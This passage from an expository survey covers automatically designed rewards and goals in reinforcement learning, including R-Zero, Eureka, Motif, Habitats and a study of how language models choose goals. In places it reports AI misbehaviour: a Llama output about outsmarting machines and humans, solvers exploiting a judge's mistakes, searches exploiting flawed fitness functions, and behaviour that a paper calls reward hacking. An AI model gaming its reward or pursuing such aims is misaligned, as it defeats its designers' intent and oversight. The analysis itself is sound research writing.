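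R-Zero raised the average mathematics score of Qwen3-4B by about 6.5 points and the scores of two models derived from Llama by 2.1 and 2.7. Training the Challenger seems to have mattered more here. Qwen3-4B scored 49.9 with the full method and 45.0 with an untrained Challenger, though the difference was only 1.6 points for the larger Qwen3-8B. Removing the penalty for similar questions lowered Qwen3-4B's score by 3.3 points, so the narrow loop is a risk for language models too.

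When Huang and colleagues kept the loop running, models of every size eventually got worse. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after the first round, and the 4-billion-parameter model peaked after three. One plausible explanation is that the answer key is based on majority vote, so nothing outside the model corrects an error that most of its answers share. Absolute Zero uses Python to correct such errors, and its 7- and 14-billion-parameter models were still improving after 200 training steps on tests like its practice problems, while the 3-billion-parameter model levelled off. However, a reliable check does not control everything the model learns. In one answer, the Llama model wrote of a plan to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call for more safety research on such systems, though a single passage is little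 evidence of what the model would do.

Several successors change where the check comes from. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains models to answer questions by searching, and uses an external search system to ground both the questions and the answers. *J-Zero* (2026) extends the method to tasks without checkable answers by adding a third model as a judge. The judge's training starts from a fixed set of preferences between pairs of answers. Because the judge is part of the objective, the solver can gain by exploiting its mistakes. In *COvolve* (2026), language models write both the environments and the policies that act in them, and the two sides play a zero-sum game. An adversary in such a game has an incentive to make environments unsolvable, like the one that chose the walled-off corridor, unless something else keeps them solvable.

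## Reward functions found by search or written by language models

The adversaries in AMIGo and PAIRED choose the tasks, but people wrote the formulas that turn success or failure into reward. A program can also search for those formulas by training an agent on each of many reward functions and keeping the function whose agent does best by the designer's criterion.

### The optimal reward framework

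Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave this search an exact definition. The designer supplies an agent with a particular learning algorithm, a set of candidate reward functions, a distribution of environments, and a fitness function F that scores the complete history h of an agent's lifetime. The optimal reward function is

r* = arg max E[F(h)],

which means the candidate r with the highest average fitness. The average covers the different environments and the lifetimes of agents that learn from r in them. F is the designer's criterion, and the agent never receives it. Because F scores the whole lifetime, early mistakes included, a reward that produces perfect behaviour too late can still score badly.

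The candidates always include the criterion itself, used directly as the reward. If F counts meals, for example, each meal earns a reward of 1. The best candidate does at least as well as this one, and it can do better if the learner has some limitation.

The best reward function for a given criterion can depend on the agent's discount. Suppose the agent in the corridor has a discount of 0, so it considers only its next reward. It learns to step right from cell 3, but in every other cell both moves are worth 0, so it wanders and takes 13 steps on average to reach the end. If every move to the right earns an extra 0.5, it goes right each time and arrives in 4 steps. The same bonus made an agent with a discount of 0.9 step back and forth between cells 2 and 3 forever.

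Potential-based shaping can't help a short-sighted agent with discount factor γ = 0, because the shaping reward γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) reduces to −Φ(s), which doesn't depend on the agent's action. Shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, which is undesirable when the agent's limitations make the best policy for the original reward a poor one.

### What the searches found

The Hungry Thirsty world that Booth and colleagues gave to their participants comes from the 2009 paper, in which Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Fitness was the number of steps on which the agent wasn't hungry, so thirst didn't directly affect it. The best reward function still penalised thirst by 0.04, giving −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was hungry but not thirsty. Every function that beat the best one based only on hunger also penalised thirst,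 and fitness peaked sharply at a penalty of 0.04. With larger penalties, the agent spent so much time at the water that it ate too little.

Some of the gain came from better exploration and was unrelated to water. A reward of 1 when the agent was not hungry and 0 otherwise did very badly, while one that gave a small negative reward for hunger did much better. The two rank policies the same way, since one is a shifted and rescaled copy of the other. But the learner's estimates start near 0, so when everything it tries brings a negative reward, untried actions look better and it explores.

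The same paper describes the experiment with food in boxes, in which the best reward made an agent practise on empty boxes. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) gives the reward values for a second version, in which food was always available. Opening a box earned 0.1 if the other box was closed and 0.2 if it was open. An agent with this reward ran back and forth and ate from both boxes, whereas one with the direct translation mostly waited beside a single box for it to close. Other reward functions made agents open boxes even more often, but those agents didn't stop to eat.

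In the 2010 paper's other experiment, the direct translation failed almost completely. A simulated bird searches three dead-end corridors for a worm at the end of one of them. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird can see a worm only from the same cell. The bird plans with a model it learns of its world, but the model assumes that the current observation contains everything relevant, so it keeps predicting worms where the bird has found them before.

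The candidate rewards had two parts, one for having just eaten and one for novelty. The novelty part was 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same state.

| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translation | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None, so the bird moves at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

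Under the best reward, an action the bird hasn't taken for 20 steps earns 0.94, over six times the reward for eating. This makes the bird search systematically throughout its life, but only partly makes up for its poor memory. A bird that remembered which ends it had checked would need about nine steps per worm and could eat more than 1,000.

The best reward also depends on the environments used in the search. If worms grew back where the bird had just eaten, staying put would be best by the criterion. But staying put would earn the bird only about 0.15 per step, so a bird trained on this reward would fly off. It would competently pursue a goal that matched the criterion only in the old environments, much like the CoinRun agents that ran past the coin.

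### Learning a reward by gradient

Exhaustive search works only for reward functions with a handful of numbers in them. Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, used a neural network with parameters η instead. The network reads everything that has happened in the agent's lifetime so far, including the main rewards, and outputs the next reward. Training has two loops:

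1. In the inner loop, an agent with a random initial policy learns from the network's rewards alone. Each update changes its policy parameters θ to raise the return of those rewards.
2. In the outer loop, the program calculates how a small change in η would have changed θ, and how the changed θ would have affected the main reward over the rest of the lifetime. It then adjusts η to increase that main reward.

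Each lifetime brings a new agent and a new task, so only the reward network carries over.

Suppose an agent chooses between object A, with a main reward of 1, and object C, with a main reward of 0. The probability of choosing A is 1/(1 + e^−θ), and θ starts at 0, so the odds are even at first. The learned reward is η for A and 0 for C. At θ = 0, the slope of the expected learned reward with respect to θ is η/4, so one inner update with a learning rate of 4 moves θ to η. The expected main reward is then 1/(1 + e^−η). Its slope at η = 0 is 0.25, so the outer loop raises η. If A had a main reward of −1, the slope would be −0.25 and the outer loop would lower η.

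A real lifetime can contain thousands of inner updates, too many to trace, so the algorithm follows the effect of η through only a few of them and uses a second network to estimate the main reward still to come. Veeriah and colleagues used a similar calculation to find auxiliary tasks.

In four kinds of grid world, the learned rewards encouraged different things:

| World | What the agent doesn't know at first | What the learned reward encouraged |
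|---|---|---|
| Empty rooms | Where a hidden goal is | Visiting new places until the goal is found, then going straight to it |
| Three objects | Whether A or C is worth more (B is always bad) | Trying A and C in turn, avoiding B, then repeating the better one |
| Key and boxes | The same, with a key needed to open the boxes | Fetching the key first |
| Changing objects | Which of A and C is currently good, since they swap every 250 episodes | Committing less to the current favourite shortly before a swap |

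These rewards came to encourage something like curiosity where it was useful, although nobody had written a novelty bonus into them. In the empty rooms, the curiosity stopped once the agent had found the goal, while a count-based bonus and Pathak and colleagues' curiosity module kept drawing the agent away from it. The outer loop's long horizon also mattered. When Zheng and colleagues had it maximise the return of single episodes, results got worse in three of the four worlds, because trying an unknown object can ruin one episode but improve later ones.

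They also compared transferring the learned reward with transferring a policy. RL², a method that carries a trained policy from one lifetime to the next, did better under the original conditions because its agents already knew how to move around. But when the left and right actions were swapped, and up and down were too, RL² did poorly in the three-object world, while the learned reward could still train new agents. The reward also worked for agents with extra diagonal moves and for agents that used Q-learning, although the search had used another algorithm. This seems to conflict with Booth and colleagues' finding that reward functions overfit to one learner, but both can be true, since a reward can be useful to a second learner without being the best one for it. The grid worlds were also small, and these experiments did not show that such a reward still works when the task changes.

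### Eureka and Motif

A language model can shorten the search by writing plausible reward functions to begin with. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, adopted the 2010 definition of the problem, including a fitness function that scores finished policies, and had GPT-4 propose the candidates:

1. GPT-4 receives the simulator's source code, without any reward function, and a sentence describing the task.
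2. It writes 16 reward functions as Python code.
3. A program trains an agent on each one that runs and scores the agent with the fitness function.
4. GPT-4 receives the best reward function and a summary of how each of its terms and the fitness score changed during training. It then writes 16 revisions.

Each run produced 80 reward functions over five rounds, and each task had five runs. Step 4 includes a summary because a single score doesn't show which term of a reward caused a failure. If a term hardly changed during training, for example, GPT-4 could rescale or replace it.

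The loop selects reward functions by the behaviour they produce in training, so one can score well even if its code doesn't make sense. In a published example about turning an object with a robot hand, GPT-4 added a term named as a penalty for spinning too fast. But its formula makes the penalty largest just above a speed of 0.5 and almost zero by 1.5, so the fastest spins are barely penalised.

Across 29 simulated robot tasks, Eureka's rewards matched or beat those written by the benchmarks' own experts on 24 (83%), with an average normalised improvement of 52%. Training with Eureka's rewards and a planned sequence of easier tasks also taught a simulated five-fingered hand to spin a pen. Ma and colleagues kept learning settings that others had tuned for the human rewards, which if anything put Eureka at a disadvantage, but Eureka could test hundreds of candidates directly against the task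 score. The comparison therefore supports GPT-4 combined with a large search, but is little evidence of how good GPT-4's first attempts were, and some of those didn't run.

Eureka needs a fitness function. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) replaces it with a language model's preferences. The model reads descriptions of two situations from a game and picks the one it prefers, and training then fits a reward function r to many such choices. The usual formula for this is

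P(a preferred to b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)).

If the language model chooses finding a staircase over walking down a corridor three times out of four, the staircase's reward should be higher by ln 3, or about 1.1. A reinforcement-learning agent then trains on this reward, alone or together with the main reward, and the language model isn't needed during play. MaestroMotif (2024), the successor to Motif, uses the same kind of feedback to build a library of skills.

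### Habitats

Eureka searches for a good reward for one known task. *Habitats* (Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama, 2026), a Google DeepMind project, instead evolves a population of objectives with no target task. Each member of the population pairs a reward function written in Python with a policy trained on it.

In every generation, a program scores every policy under every reward function. A pair survives if its policy gets the highest score in the population on its own reward and also beats a policy that acts at random. In this invented example from a card game, the random policy scores below every number on the diagonal:

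| Policy trained on | Score for ascending cards | Score for equally spaced cards | Score for three of a kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascending cards | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Equally spaced cards | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| Three of a kind | 0 | 1 | 6 |

The second policy beats the first at putting cards in ascending order, so the first pair is removed and the other two remain. In a real run, a policy trained on a mixture of products and arithmetic progressions displaced four specialist policies in this way, including one that sorted cards.

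A language model produces the next generation of rewards using two prompts, the Planner and the Mutator. The Planner receives the survivors, the table of scores and two summary numbers. The first number, specialist quality, is the average of the diagonal after each column is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The second, behavioural diversity, is the average difference in direction between the rescaled rows. In the example, quality is 0.96 and diversity is 0.72. High quality with low diversity means that the policies have become too alike, and the Planner's instructions then call for more radical changes. The Planner sets the number of new rewards, selects up to three parents for each and describes the change to make. The Mutator turns each description into code.

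Bolouri and colleagues compared Habitats with two simpler versions: direct mutation, which keeps the parents but removes the Planner, and independent generation, which removes both. The table gives diversity in the final generation, averaged over three runs.

| Environment | Habitats | Direct mutation | Independent generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Cart with a pole | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
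| Hopping robot | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Running robot (Cheetah) | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Average | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

On average, Habitats ended up 1.8 times as diverse as direct mutation and 2.5 times as diverse as independent generation, with slightly higher final specialist quality. The policies included one that galloped backwards and another that crawled on its belly. However, each method measures diversity with its own rewards, so the scores aren't directly comparable, and a population could score higher because its rewards separate similar policies more sharply. Three runs per environment also leave a lot of uncertainty. In the card game, the standard deviation between runs was about 0.2 for Habitats and 0.27 for direct mutation.

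A test on ten new card tasks avoids the problem of scale. The researchers fixed the tasks before evolution began and gave each method a library of 15 of its surviving policies. A new agent learned which library policy to use at each step, and the researchers compared this agent with one that learned the task from scratch for 20,000 episodes. Ties count as half a win.

| Episodes of training on the new task | Habitats library | Direct mutation library | Independent generation library |
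|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 46.7% | 48.3% | 36.7% |
| 10,000 | 61.7% | 53.3% | 46.7% |
| 20,000 | 61.7% | 56.7% | 46.7% |

With 10,000 episodes, the Habitats library did better than learning from scratch did in twice the time. Its average score was higher on three tasks, equal on five and lower on two. The agents that learned from scratch had identical scores in all three runs, even on tasks they hadn't mastered, so there may be only one independent comparison per task.

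These figures also leave out the training needed to build the library. Each of its 15 policies trained for 20,000 episodes, for a total of at least 300,000 before counting the policies that died out. If the library saves 10,000 episodes per task, it would take at least 30 tasks to make up for that training. Three of the ten test tasks also weren't very new, because evolution had already produced rewards for ascending cards, three of a kind, and a pair around a different card.

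The choice of language model made a large difference to diversity. In the card game, Gemini 4 Argon reached a final diversity of 0.80. Bolouri and colleagues conclude that Habitats will improve as language models improve, but Gemini 3.8 Flash produced less diversity than the older Gemini 3.5 Flash, about 0.38 compared with 0.49.

### Whether language models choose goals as people do

Motif and Habitats both use a language model's judgments about what is worth pursuing. Researchers often justify this by saying that models learn human ideas of what is interesting from human writing. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) tested a version of that claim on 175 people and five models in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*.

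In their game, a player repeatedly chooses one of six potions and tries to brew it by picking ingredients in the right order. Recipes have two or four ingredients, and some build on the recipes of other potions. After 144 free choices, participants took a surprise test on every potion. They earned no extra pay for learning the recipes, so someone who cared only about success could find one recipe and brew it repeatedly.

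Most people didn't do that. They brewed successfully on 40% of their choices and scored 64% on the surprise test. Their choices were nearly as varied as an even spread over 5.3 of the six potions. Many worked through possible recipes in a fixed order and later cycled through the potions they had learned, as if rehearsing.

The models behaved differently, and not all in the same way:

- GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B succeeded more often than people during the game but did much worse on the test, because they kept brewing what they already knew.
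- Claude Sonnet 4.5 did poorly throughout, though it improved when the potions became acrobatic moves.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest. It learned almost every recipe and chose easy potions about as often as people did, but its choices were less varied.
- Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments to imitate people, also failed to match them.

Molinaro and colleagues ran each model 50 times, and runs of the same model were far more alike than different people were. Every model was also further from its nearest human than people were from their nearest neighbour. Asking models to reason first raised their success rates but did not make their choices reliably humanlike. Telling them to act as student participants changed little. The paper describes the repeated brewing as reward hacking, which seems harsh because the game included no instruction to learn all six recipes.

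These results weaken the case for using a model as a stand-in for human curiosity, but they don't rule it out. The models in the study were playing the game, whereas Motif uses a model to judge situations and Habitats uses one to invent objectives. A model might be able to predict what people find interesting and still not choose it when playing. The study's closest test of this was prompting the models to act as participants, and the results gave little support for using models as stand-ins. The five models date from 2025, and newer ones may differ, although a check with GPT-5.4 on the original computer version of the game led to the same conclusion.

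Habitats also depends less on human taste than the usual justification suggests. If the aim is a varied set of learnable skills, training on an objective shows whether it can be learned, and the table of scores shows whether the resulting behaviour is new. Human taste matters more in Motif, where the model's preferences directly determine the reward.

### The regress of criteria

All of these methods take over a decision that an engineer would otherwise make, but each leaves another decision in its place.

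| Method | What it finds automatically | What people still choose |
|---|---|---|
| Search by Singh and colleagues | The reward values | The fitness function, the environments and what the reward may depend on |
| Learned reward network | A reward that depends on the agent's history | The main reward and the range of tasks |
| Eureka | The reward code | The fitness function and the task description |
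| Motif | A reward for each situation | The language model and the question put to it |
| Habitats | A changing set of objectives | The survival rule, the prompts and the measure of diversity |

The designer still has to choose an objective with any of these methods, but choosing a fitness function can be much easier than choosing a reward. A hand-written reward has to express what the designer wants and also guide a particular learner towards it, while a fitness function only has to express what the designer wants. "Count the steps on which the agent isn't hungry" is easy to write, but a thirst penalty of 0.04 is very hard to guess, as the mistakes of Booth's participants suggest. The fitness function can also be as sparse as the designer likes, since it only has to rank finished agents, although a search still needs some candidates that score above zero.

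A drawback of automatic search is that it is more likely to exploit flaws in the fitness function. Suppose one candidate reward in 100 produces an agent that gets a high score by exploiting such a flaw. An engineer who tries 16 independent candidates has a 15% chance of finding at least one such reward, and a search through 400 has a 98% chance. The engineer might notice the odd behaviour and discard the candidate, but an automatic search keeps it if its score is the highest. Eureka can take written comments from a person between rounds, which would catch some of these cases, but that makes the person's judgement the criterion.

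Habitats comes closest to removing the choice, because its designers don't specify what any agent should achieve. Its survival rule barely restricts the objectives either. A reward for standing still would survive as long as one policy stood still better than the rest. The rule therefore can't explain why the population contains gallops and card puzzles, but the prompts explain much of this. They contain a request for a "SIMPLE and interesting objective" and examples, including "running backward" for the Cheetah robot and hopping as high as possible for the hopping robot. Those two examples match the backward gallop, which the paper presents as its clearest discovery, and the behaviour of a policy named the Pogo Stick. Other objectives, such as moving a cart at a steady speed with its pole hanging down, weren't among the examples. These came from the language model, and so indirectly from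 the people whose writing it was trained on.

Letting the agent choose its own goals doesn't end the regress either. Gershman proposes that an agent pick goals by expected prediction error, but he chose that rule, using five criteria of his own. No one decided that reproduction should count in natural evolution, but someone has to decide what counts as survival in a simulated version. If that decision has no connection to what the designer wants, there is no reason to expect useful agents. Bolouri and colleagues accept a version of this point in their statement on responsible use, where they call for independent evaluation and human approval before anyone deploys such agents outside a simulation.
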